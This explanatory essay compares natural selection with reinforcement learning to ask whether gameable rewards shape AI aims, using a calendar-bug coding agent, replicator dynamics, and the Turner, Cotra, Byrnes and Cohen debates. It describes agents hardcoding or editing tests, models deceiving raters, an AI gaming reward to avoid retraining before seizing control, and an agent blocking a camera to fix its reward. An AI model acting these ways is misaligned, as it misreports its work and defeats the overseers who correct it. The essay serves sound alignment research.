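# Does a gameable training signal matter if AI systems do not aim at reward?

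## Reproduction, reward and the question at issue

Natural selection and AI training both build complicated behaviour by trial and error, keeping some of what they try and discarding the rest. They select differently. In evolution, traits spread when the organisms that carry them leave more descendants, and nobody has to measure success. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a program scores what the system does and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Sometimes a system can raise its score without doing the task its developers intended. Writers on AI safety often infer that AI objectives are easier to game than evolution's. How much this inference matters depends on whether trained systems ever come to aim at the score, which is disputed.

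### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits software on its own, to fix a calendar program that treats 1900 as a leap year. The program counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, but century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The agent writes a patch, and the training software runs unit tests, which are short programs that call the code with a known input and check the output. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training such agents, splits the tests into two kinds. Some fail before the repair and should pass after it, like a check that 1900 is not a leap year. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, like checks on 2000, 2023 and 2024. The agent receives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this all-or-nothing reward a standard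 recipe for training software engineering agents.

The *policy* is the trained system viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation, such as the possible patches for a bug report. The *reward* is the number that the training process computes for an action or a whole episode and uses to update the policy. The *grader* is whatever computes the reward. Here the grader is the unit tests, but in other cases it is a human rater, another AI, or a reward model, which is a network that predicts human ratings.

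That leaves the update. Policy gradient methods, a widely used family, make sampled actions more likely in proportion to how far their reward exceeds the average. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained small language models this way, with 16 attempts at each programming problem. In one of their two algorithms every attempt gets an "advantage":

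advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) ÷ (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose that 4 of 16 patches to the calendar program pass every test. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing patch has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing patch about −0.58. Three of the four passing patches add the century rule, while the fourth adds a line that returns "not a leap year" when the input is exactly 1900. The fourth patch still gets 2100 wrong, but it has the same advantage of 1.73 because the formula has no term for how a patch passed. If all 16 patches pass, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

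Training assigns credit just as coarsely within a single attempt. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on an agent that learns the video game Pong. The agent plays 100 games of 200 decisions each, winning 12 and losing 88. The update then makes all 2,400 decisions from the won games more likely and all 17,600 from the lost games less likely, including the good ones. Useful moves become more likely on balance only over thousands of games.

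The patch that singles out 1900 is an instance of *specification gaming* because it scores well by an unintended route and leaves the grader intact. *Reward tampering* is a change to the grader or to the recorded reward. For example, the agent could change the expected answer for 1900 in the test file, or make the test runner report success whatever happens. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, makes both easy, since an agent can hardcode the test cases or edit the testing files. Many researchers call both *reward hacking*. A *gameable signal* is a reward that can be high when the agent has not done the intended task.

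Real cases can be much longer than one line. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a visible test suite that checks features one at a time and a hidden suite that checks them in combination. One "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Every frontier agent got nearly full marks on the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, and the largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too harsh, although the memorised table is harder to excuse. An agent that builds each feature properly but fails to make them work together would produce the same gap, and weaker models, which one would expect to fail in that way, had larger gaps.

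### Selection without a grader

Evolution happens wherever there is replication, variation and selection (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*). Genes make copies of themselves, the copies vary through errors and recombination, and variants that help their carriers survive and reproduce become more common. No step in this process computes a score. Biologists use the term *inclusive genetic fitness* for an organism's contribution to later generations' genes, through its own offspring and its effect on relatives' offspring, but this quantity only describes what happened. The organism's genes would have spread just as far if no biologist had calculated it, whereas the agent's policy changes only because the test software returned a 1. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) likewise says that nature's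 fitness function emerges from survival and reproduction and is not written down anywhere.

Both natural selection and selection by a designed metric can occur in animals or in computers. A breeder who mates the fastest horses applies a metric, as does an engineer who evolves controllers for a walking robot and lets the ones that travel farthest have offspring. In other digital experiments, which Lehman and colleagues class with natural selection, programs copy themselves and compete for processor time without an explicit fitness function. The literature review *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (2020) warns that a fitness function someone writes may contain loopholes that evolving programs easily exploit, but it raises this familiar worry only about selection by a designed metric.

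### The exchange between Cannell and Byrnes

The sharpest statement of the contrast is in the comments under Jacob Cannell's 2023 post, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Cannell argues against a well-known analogy between evolution and AI training. According to the analogy, evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, yet humans invented condoms, so people who train an AI for one goal may get a system with another. Cannell answers that humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than ten thousand to one, which makes human evolution a success when measured by genetic fitness.

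Commenters disputed the measure. One, TekhneMakre, imagined a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, while each copy of the gene slightly lowers the reproduction of every member of the species. The gene spreads to everyone, even if the species then dies out, because selection within a species tracks a gene's relative frequency, not its total number of copies. Cannell replied that selection also acts between larger groups, so a gene like that can fail in the long run because it spreads too successfully.

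This argument was hard to settle because the answer depends on what evolution is taken to aim at. TekhneMakre's gene looks like a hack if the aim is a large and thriving population, but it succeeds if the aim is relative frequency. Gaming requires both a score and an intention that the score was meant to serve. Natural selection has neither, and reproduction can't be gamed partly because nobody set it as an objective.

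Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, had argued in an earlier essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, that AI training and evolution share a structure in which an outer algorithm (the learning rule, or natural selection) edits an inner algorithm that acts (the policy, or the brain). Under Cannell's post, Byrnes was willing to call both processes reinforcement learning. A standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as using observed rewards to learn an optimal or nearly optimal policy, which can describe evolution if "reward" means inclusive genetic fitness and "policy" means a genome.

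Cannell disagrees, arguing that natural selection has no reward function. On this account, a reward function is inherently a proxy. Engineers design one to approximate something more complex that they want, or natural selection builds one into a brain to approximate fitness. Natural selection itself has only a direction that follows from physics, which is that replicators tend to replicate.

Byrnes answered with the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its reward is whether it won the game, and winning is all the programmers wanted. Everyone counts AlphaZero as reinforcement learning, so the reward in reinforcement learning need not be a proxy for anything. Cannell agreed that this is true for games, where the environment can supply the reward directly, but found the point uninteresting. General-purpose robots and self-driving cars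 face open-ended tasks, where designing a correct reward function is much of the challenge.

Byrnes seems right that a signal isn't gameable by definition just because it is computed, since a computed reward can coincide with the goal. Cannell seems right about most of the work that people want AI systems to do. The calendar bug falls between these cases. A tester could rule out the special case for 1900 by checking every year from 1 to 9999, but nobody can check every input to an operating system. Finer scoring doesn't automatically help either. Li and colleagues compared the all-or-nothing reward with the share of tests passed, and found that the share could reinforce brute-force programs and programs fitted to the given tests, while penalising nearly correct ones that needed a small fix. In their main comparison, the two rewards performed about equally when the trained model had one attempt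 per problem (40.9% solved with the share, 40.6% without), and the share did slightly worse with sixteen attempts (55.6% against 57.6%).

The remaining contrast is therefore narrower than the slogan suggests. When developers train a system on open-ended tasks, a grader scores its behaviour, and that behaviour can score well without producing the outcome the developers want. A gene's effects, by contrast, affect its spread directly, without a grader in between.

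### Fast signals under slow ones

Ground truth arrives late and carries little information. Gwern gives the example of a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, which is one bit spread over millions or billions of decisions. Real companies therefore steer by quick internal measures such as the number of daily users, which can rise while the company loses money. Gwern finds the same two levels in many systems. A slow outer loss (a reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better) consists of ground truth such as death, bankruptcy or failure to reproduce. It constrains a fast inner loss that drives most of the learning and may be wrong.

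DeepMind used this arrangement to train agents to play team capture-the-flag in *Quake*. Within a match, each agent learned from points for flags and attacks. After each set of matches, a second process compared 30 agents by who had won and replaced poor performers with mutated copies of better ones, including their internal reward schemes. An agent that collected points on its own while its team lost would do well by its internal rewards, but the second process would remove it from the population.

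Animals have the same two levels, which complicates the contrast. Abrantes and colleagues describe evolution as slowly shaping an internal reward function, which then guides learning within a lifetime towards pleasure and away from pain. This reward function never fully matches fitness, because other organisms keep evolving and the environment changes with them. So although natural selection has no grader, it built graders into brains, and people can defeat them. Gwern retells a case from the physician Paul Brand, who worked on gloves and socks that would warn patients without a sense of pain, such as people with leprosy, of dangerous heat or pressure. The patients ignored the warnings. When the device gave electric shocks instead, patients tampered with it by switching it off, doing the dangerous thing and switching it on again, which left their hands unprotected.

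A fairer comparison, then, would be between unit tests and pain or hunger. Byrnes prefers a similar analogy, in which the genome corresponds to the code that trains an AI and a lifetime's learning corresponds to the training run. Natural selection would correspond to whatever eventually removes a bad system, such as developers who discard the model or customers who stop paying for compilers that don't work. Gwern expects outer losses to correct inner ones eventually, by altering or abandoning the lineages that went astray. This correction requires spare lineages and time; a large corporation, for example, can take decades to fail.

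### What the signal measures, what it strengthens and what the system wants

People arguing about gameable signals tend to conflate what a signal measures, which behaviour it strengthens and what the trained system aims at. (Here, saying that a system "aims at" something means only that its choices reliably steer towards it.) The signal in the calendar example measures whether the tests pass. It strengthens whichever passing patches the policy produces, so a shortcut that the policy never tries gets no reinforcement, however gameable the tests are. A policy that has learned to special-case 1900 might aim at passing tests, satisfying the user, getting high reward, or nothing stable enough to count as an aim, and the patch would look the same in every case.

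The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates exploiting a faulty training reward from cheating on a task described in the system's instructions. In practice, either can happen without the other. A reward model that slightly overrates the word "genuinely" will train a chatbot to overuse it, which isn't cheating on a task. A system can also cheat on tests even if no training reward ever favoured cheating; training on documents about reward hacking can be enough. The agents in *SpecBench* gamed tests that they could see while they worked, but we can't tell from their scores alone whether a faulty reward had taught them to.

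Two views of training differ on how a gameable signal affects a system's aims. The first is that reward only reinforces whatever computations led to it, and a system can get a lot of reward without ever aiming at it. The second is that capable systems come to understand how their training scores them and to aim at reward itself, because that aim is rewarded wherever the grader can be satisfied.

The contrast between reproduction and reward is *decisive* if it settles by itself whether training goes wrong. It is *idle* if nothing that matters would change when the gameable signal was replaced with a perfect one, a reward that is high exactly when the agent has done the intended task. Training that goes wrong under a perfect reward, or goes well under a gameable one, would show that the contrast is not decisive. Showing that it is not idle would require changing only the grader and finding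 that the system then behaves differently in some way that people have reason to care about. The contrast could easily be neither decisive nor idle. For example, it might matter a great deal for the bugs that a coding agent leaves behind and much less for the agent's goals.

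## The case that training reinforces behaviour and does not instil a desire for reward

The first view starts from the update rule, in which reward is only a number that scales a change to the network. In a simplified setting, this rule becomes an equation that biologists use for natural selection, which makes it easy to see where a gameable signal affects training.

### From policy gradients to natural selection

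After each sampled action, a basic policy gradient method changes the network like this:

θ ← θ + η · A(s, a) · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The situation s might be a bug report with the code it concerns, and the action a might be a patch. πθ(a | s) is the probability the network gives to that action in that situation. The gradient, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. A(s, a) is the advantage, or how far the reward exceeds the average, and η is the step size.

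Developers of language models often use a version called GRPO, which compares attempts within a group, as in the calendar example. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) explains that GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage.

Now replace the network with a table of strategies. Strategy i has a score y_i, and its probability p_i is e^(y_i) divided by the sum of the same expression over all strategies. It earns an average reward r_i, and r̄ is the average reward of the whole policy. Ordinary gradient ascent on r̄ changes the scores at the rate

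dy_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

The *natural* policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, instead of how much the scores change. This correction cancels the factor p_i, leaving dy_i/dt = r_i − r̄, up to a constant that is the same for every strategy and so has no effect. A strategy's share grows in proportion to how much faster its score rises than the average score, which gives

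dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, where p_i is the share of a population that belongs to type i, r_i is how fast that type multiplies, and r̄ is the average rate across the population. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) derives the same form for an idealised version of PPO, another widely used policy gradient method, in the limit of very small steps.

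The equation does not specify where r_i comes from. In a population, r_i is the rate at which a type actually multiplies, while in training it is whatever the grader computes. In this simple model, reproduction and reward differ only in the values of r_i.

### Four ways to fix a bug

If the rewards stay fixed, the replicator equation has an exact solution. Each p_i is proportional to p_i(0) · exp(k r_i), where p_i(0) is the starting probability and k measures the amount of training. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for training in separate steps.

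Suppose a coding agent has four possible strategies. At the start of training, it genuinely tries to solve the problem 60% of the time, hardcodes the tests 5% of the time, gives up 35% of the time and never tampers with the grader. Genuine attempts earn an average reward of 0.7 because three in ten contain a mistake. Hardcoding always earns 1, giving up earns 0, and tampering would earn 1.

| Training (k) | Solve properly | Hardcode | Give up | Tamper | Average reward |
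|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 78% | 16% | 6% | 0% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 37% | 63% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0.89 |
| 20 | 3% | 97% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0.99 |

Early training mostly replaces giving up with honest work, and the share of attempts that really fix the bug rises from 42% to 55%. That share then falls to 26% at k = 10 and 2% at k = 20. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was steadily improving.

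If the grader gave hardcoding 0 instead of 1, proper solutions would make up over 99.9% of attempts at k = 10, so changing the reward for one strategy is enough to reverse the outcome. Yet none of the four strategies represents reward or the grader. When hardcoding earns 1, it takes over the way a faster-breeding type takes over a population.

Tampering stays at zero because training multiplies its probability, which starts at zero. A real network gives every possible output some tiny probability, but even if tampering started at one in a million, it would earn the same reward as hardcoding and grow at the same rate, so it would stay 50,000 times rarer than hardcoding.

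Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this penalty as a standard part of training from human feedback. For the strategies in the table, the best policy under the usual penalty has the same formula, with k equal to 1 divided by the penalty's strength, so the penalty works like stopping training early. A penalty of 0.1 would hold the agent at the k = 10 row, where hardcoding already accounts for most attempts.

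### What changes in a real network

Ordinary policy gradients keep the factor p_i that the natural gradient removes, so they reinforce rare strategies slowly even when those strategies earn high reward. At the start of the example, an ordinary gradient would leave hardcoding's share almost unchanged while the share of proper solutions grew. If these are the only two strategies and hardcoding starts at 5% of attempts, it reaches half of all attempts at k ≈ 10 under the natural gradient. The ordinary gradient needs about four times as much training with the same step size.

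In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) test learning algorithms on matching pennies, where the learner wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. By the time the opponent switches, the ordinary policy gradient has made tails so unlikely that the learner is slow to start choosing tails again. An algorithm equivalent to the replicator equation adapts much faster.

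Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under ordinary gradients, too, the share of every strategy that earns less than the highest reward eventually shrinks to zero, so honest work still disappears after the delay. Among strategies that tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead. Tampering that starts out at one in a million would therefore fall further and further behind hardcoding.

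A bigger difference between the table and a real network is that the network's strategies share weights. An update that makes hardcoding more likely therefore also changes behaviour that the agent never sampled. It could make editing the test file more likely, if the network produces both shortcuts with some of the same mechanisms, or it could make it less likely. The zero in the tampering column is the least realistic number in the example, and only experiments can show which effect occurs in real networks.

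### Reward as a "cognition-updater"

The best-known argument for this view is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Turner argued that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce systems whose main aim is reward. He calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward.

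The argument is partly a criticism of how people describe reinforcement learning. A standard textbook describes it as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". That is a fair description of the training algorithm, which does push average reward up, but it makes it easy to assume, without further argument, that the trained policy must have the same aim. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to make that assumption less likely.

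Turner's example is a robot that learns to put away trash. A person presses a button whenever the robot drops trash into a can, and each press strengthens the habits that led the robot to do so, such as recognising trash and grasping it. Later the robot works out that the button causes these updates. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, since the presses strengthened its past decisions, which were about trash, and never reinforced a thought about the button.

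Sam Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, makes the same point by comparing reinforcement learning to breeding dogs. Someone tells 100 dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the rest. Eventually the dogs sit on command, though none of them has ever had a biscuit. Ringer thinks this is a closer analogy than the usual one, in which reward is a biscuit and the dog sits in order to get it.

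This picture fits the update rule. The advantage scales the change to the weights after the episode, and the basic algorithm doesn't give it to the network as an input. Ringer also concludes that a learned goal will obviously be something other than "get more reward", because the model doesn't see the reward. That doesn't follow, because people can aim at things they will never observe, like being remembered after they die. A coding agent can often read the tests, and it may have learned from its training text that tests like these determine rewards. Ringer does allow that training could favour a model with an internal goal that closely tracks the reward, and that such a model might deceive people to score well.

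Turner later corrected the description of the mechanism too. The original essay described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In a November 2022 edit, Turner noted that this isn't true of policy gradients in general, and the essay now describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The correction matters because the gradient points towards whatever change makes the patch more likely, regardless of which part of the network mainly produced the patch. If a habit of copying expected outputs produced the special case for 1900, the update could also strengthen a much weaker tendency to consider what the tests check, provided that tendency favoured the same patch.

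### Why exploration matters

Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward. Turner discusses value iteration, an algorithm that estimates how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from later states to earlier ones. If taking a drug on the other side of the world had a huge reward, the algorithm would pass that value back, step by step, until the agent set off to get the drug.

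These guarantees need conditions that real training doesn't meet. The natural policy gradient result above, for example, assumes a starting distribution that covers every state. Turner points out that a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so nobody would build one that explores like that. In a later discussion, he gave the example of a game-playing agent that could earn an enormous reward with one exact sequence of 300 actions. Ordinary training would almost certainly never find that sequence, so the agent would never learn to use it.

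Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, replied that incomplete exploration wouldn't teach an agent to pursue the intended task instead of reward unless doing the task and getting reward coincided perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. Steven Byrnes answered that they might coincide closely in the first examples an agent meets. The agent could then come to want the task, the reward or both, and by the time doing the task and getting reward diverged, it might be capable enough to avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

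Both points seem right, but for different shortcuts. Turner's argument applies well to tampering, because the agent in the worked example never samples it. It doesn't apply to hardcoding, which the agent already tries once in 20 attempts. Limited exploration protects people from exploits that the policy is unlikely to find by chance, but a language model that has read a lot of bad code will find quite a few.

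### Selection for everything that comes with reward

Turner rejects the objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce systems that aim at it. Turner argues that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that organisms aim at genetic fitness, since evolution selected for it. Turner also answers the objection more directly with an example in which an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward is then equally selecting for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so it does not favour an agent that cares about reward over one that cares about the goal or about red objects.

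An experiment Ringer describes shows how this can go wrong even with a good reward. Researchers trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent kept running right. Training had rewarded going to the coin and going right equally, and the agent learned to go right.

Barzdukas and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment with a small language model. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answered correctly when the prompt carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B, while Bob did the opposite. They then ran reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy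 rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B, even though the questions were the same. Training only on questions labelled B instead led the model to answer as Bob.

The grader in this experiment was perfect on the training questions, but the model got much worse elsewhere. The result is artificial because the researchers had put both characters into the model beforehand. Still, it shows that a perfect reward strengthens whatever comes along with success, which here included a habit of refusing.

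Christiano mainly objects to the other half of Turner's claim, that selection gives reward optimizers no advantage. He argued that when a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Over time, gradient descent should then favour choosing actions for their expected reward.

Whether training favours a policy that pursues reward over one that pursues the task depends on the grader. Turner's example stipulates that reward and the goal always coincide, so a policy that pursues the goal can do as well as one that pursues reward. With a gameable signal, a policy can earn high reward without achieving the goal. In the worked example, proper solutions earn 0.7 and hardcoding earns 1, so a policy that pursues reward can outscore one that pursues the task. This is the best reason to think that gameability could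 matter for a system's aims as well as its habits.

Even so, training favours any policy that passes the tests. A policy that aims at reward and a policy that simply copies expected outputs both receive a reward of 1, and the copying policy may be far more common at the start. Christiano's argument favours reward-seeking in particular only if there are tasks where the simpler shortcut fails and thinking about the grader succeeds. Turner acknowledges that if training covers many different tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, all of them could reinforce thoughts about reward, while only mazes would reinforce a habit specific to mazes. But Turner adds that this still selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

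### Would an agent press its own button?

Turner's last argument is about agents that already have goals and understand how they are trained. If the trash robot cares about putting trash away, it can foresee that pressing its own button would make it care about button presses instead. It leaves the button alone because less trash would then get put away. Turner thinks that most goals would give an agent this kind of reason to avoid the button, and compares such an agent to people who avoid a drug because they don't want to become addicts. Until an agent can foresee this, people should keep the button out of its reach, much as they keep cocaine away from a baby.

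The argument assumes that the agent cares about what happens after the update. An agent that cares only about finishing its current episode would have no reason to protect its later goals. The argument also assumes that pressing the button erodes the goal that led to the press, but whether it does depends on the kind of training. Byrnes illustrates this with an agent that wants raspberries to get eaten. If it learns continually within a lifetime, as people do, it should avoid addictive drugs, which might make it stop caring about raspberries. If selection works more like evolution, it should try to have as many descendants as possible, since they will inherit its love of raspberries and eat more of them. Byrnes compares training that updates a policy at the end of each episode to the evolutionary case. Under such training, scoring well could preserve an agent's goal instead of replacing it.

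Evidence from human beings is also awkward for Turner. The essay's example of a reward optimizer is someone who would rather have the reward of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure without the pizza. Turner notes that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are probably not the same thing, but still considers the fact that some people strongly value reward to be the best remaining evidence that agents might come to do so. Turner expects AI systems to have such values, but only as secondary ones.

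### Systems that learn to plan

The essay's arguments apply better to some algorithms than to others. In September 2023 Turner added a note to clarify that the essay addresses *model-free* policy gradient methods, such as PPO and its ancestor REINFORCE. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions without building a model of the environment to plan with. A *model-based* system predicts what its actions will lead to and chooses among them, so it can search for the actions with the most predicted reward. Turner had already agreed in 2022 that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as doing this, would maximise reward, but he thought it a poor guide to real systems.

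Gwern thinks the restriction fails even on its own terms, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that plans. Suppose a system must repeatedly choose between two levers, and at first only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull left. If the reward moves to the right lever after training, the network keeps pulling left and gets nothing. A network with memory can be trained in the same way, but with access to its past rewards and practice through many such swaps. When the reward moves again, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches, even though its weights are frozen. It tracks which lever gives the reward, although the algorithm that trained it has no model of the levers.

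This is a good objection to inferring a trained system's behaviour from its training algorithm, but it is weaker as evidence of a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The network's only task with the levers is to get reward, so it never has to choose between the task and the reward. It also receives its past rewards as inputs, which the basic algorithm doesn't provide. Coding agents are an intermediate case because they don't usually see their training reward, but they often run tests and read the results while they work.

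Gwern argues that language models belong on the model-based side because they learn from a vast amount of text written by people who plan. Turner argues that the essay's lesson extends beyond the model-free case it analysed. They also disagree about AlphaZero, which searches through possible moves guided by a network's estimates of who will win. Gwern thinks it aims at the reward for winning. Turner counts a system as optimising reward if most of its power comes from explicit search on reward, and he thinks AlphaZero relies too heavily on its learned estimates to qualify.

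None of these objections refutes the narrower claim in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) that running a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily give a system that acts to maximise its reward function. Gwern's first network, for example, keeps pulling a lever that no longer gives reward. But this claim leaves open how often capable systems will end up aiming at reward.

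### Turner's defence and concession

By 2025, language models were special-casing tests often enough that people asked Turner whether the essay had been wrong. Turner's reply, a post dated 19 December 2025, separates three claims. The first is that the definition of reward does not make it a trained system's target. The second is that reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings. The third is a prediction that systems trained with reinforcement learning won't primarily optimise the reward signal. Turner stands by all three, but only the third could conflict with observations of reward hacking.

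Turner defends the essay by distinguishing specification gaming from pursuing reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it returns the largest possible number. The essay was about pursuing reward for its own sake, and Turner thinks that what people had seen in language models was almost entirely specification gaming. As evidence, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment in which models very rarely altered their own reward. Turner nearly missed the distinction too, and had drafted a post admitting that some of the essay's predictions had failed.

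In the worked example, hardcoding rises to 97% of attempts even though no strategy represents reward, so hardcoding tests is not, on its own, evidence that a model wants reward. A model's writing "to get higher reward, I should do this" while reasoning is also only weak evidence. According to Turner, the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how people write about AI, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for itself.

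Specification gaming and reward tampering are harder to tell apart in practice. One commenter described a model that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it reported zero seconds. That looks like specification gaming if the timer is only an input the grader reads, and like reward tampering if the timer is part of the grader. Another commenter argued that recent models show a weak form of reward optimisation. They seem to aim to "solve the task", but the task they pursue is sometimes closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant.

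Turner's definition also leaves out much of what people worry about. For example, an agent might read a bug report, work out what the hidden tests probably check and write code to satisfy them. This agent is a *reward-seeker*, meaning a policy that represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, for whatever reason. It need not be a reward optimizer, since it might refuse a high score for a task it hadn't done. Turner could be right that reward optimizers are rare even if reward-seekers are common.

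Turner has changed position on one argument, which was that reward could become a system's main goal only if thoughts about reward were reinforced early in training, when the system wouldn't yet know what reward was. People, likewise, come to care about their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models begin reinforcement learning after *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict vast amounts of text, some of it about reinforcement learning. They therefore already have the concept of reward, and training can strengthen thoughts that use it. Partly for this reason, Turner considers reward optimisation more likely now than in 2022. Pretraining may also teach models the stereotype that smart AIs chase reward, and developers could probably make a language model prioritise reward just by telling it to. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement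 learning won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously.

The concession adds a fifth strategy to the worked example, which is to work out what the grader will accept and produce that. Suppose the agent uses this strategy once in 1,000 attempts at the start and always earns 1 with it. At k = 20 it would use it in about 2% of attempts, still 50 times less often than it hardcodes, because both strategies earn the same. If hardcoding earned only 0.8 because it failed on some tasks, the new strategy would account for about 29% of attempts at k = 20 and 98% at k = 40.

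## The case that capable systems come to aim at reward

In the worked example, a strategy of finding out what the grader accepts overtakes hardcoding only if hardcoding sometimes fails. People who expect capable systems to aim at reward think this will usually happen. Developers train on many kinds of task, any fixed shortcut fails on some of them, and a system that understands its grader can adjust to each.

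### Playing the training game

The best-known version of the argument comes from Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single large model, Alex, on work as varied as software, novels, games and forecasting. Magma uses reinforcement learning, with human ratings and other measures of performance as the reward.

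Cotra assumes that Magma trains the most powerful models it can without pausing, that this kind of training is enough to produce a system that can do frontier research by itself, and that Magma ensures Alex behaves well day to day but takes only the most obvious precautions against an AI takeover. Cotra doesn't believe the two assumptions about Magma's conduct, but adopts them for the sake of argument, and concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold.

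Training makes Alex good at planning and at understanding the world, including its own situation. Alex knows that it is a machine learning model, how Magma trains it and how its human raters think. The raters make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty does. Training pushes Alex towards higher expected reward, and therefore towards using what it knows about the raters. Alex comes to look safe at all times while manipulating people when that earns more reward, which Cotra calls playing the training game.

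Suppose a human reviewer rates patches to the calendar program after reading them and trying a few dates. One agent tries to make the calendar correct. A second agent predicts how the reviewer would rate each possible patch and submits the one with the highest predicted rating. If its predictions are accurate, the second agent never scores lower than the first, because it can submit the correct patch whenever that would get the top rating. It scores higher whenever the reviewer makes a predictable mistake, such as trusting a confident summary or never trying the year 2100. But it could score lower than the first agent if it misjudges the reviewer or spends its time thinking about the reviewer instead of the calendar.

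The weak step in Cotra's argument is the inference from "training pushes expected reward up" to "Alex acts on what it knows about its raters". An update can also raise reward by strengthening a habit of writing confident summaries, which requires no understanding of the reviewer. Turner makes this point about reinforcement, and it still applies even though language models, as Turner now accepts, begin reinforcement learning with a concept of reward. Cotra's argument gets stronger as training grows more varied, because a habit of writing confident summaries doesn't raise reward on tasks such as chess.

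Alex could seek reward without valuing it for its own sake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *terminal training-gamers*, which want reward as an end, from *instrumental training-gamers*, which want it as a means. For example, an AI might want a high score so that its developers don't retrain it before it can carry out its plans for after its release. Both types count as reward-seekers. Cotra expects either type to try to take control once human oversight weakens, either to keep its rewards high or to gain freedom and resources for other goals. If Magma caught an early attempt and punished it with a large negative reward, Cotra thinks Alex would probably learn to be more patient.

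### A card in front of the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues for a similar conclusion about an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. Cohen explains the argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is and is always right. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the number and looks for actions that raise it.

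Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may depend on the number that the box displays, or on the number that reaches the camera. To test this, the agent could hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If its reward jumps to 1, the box hypothesis is false. No experiment could refute the camera hypothesis in the same way, because every reward the agent receives comes through the camera. An agent that plans for long-term reward would then have an incentive to keep the card in place and stop people from removing it.

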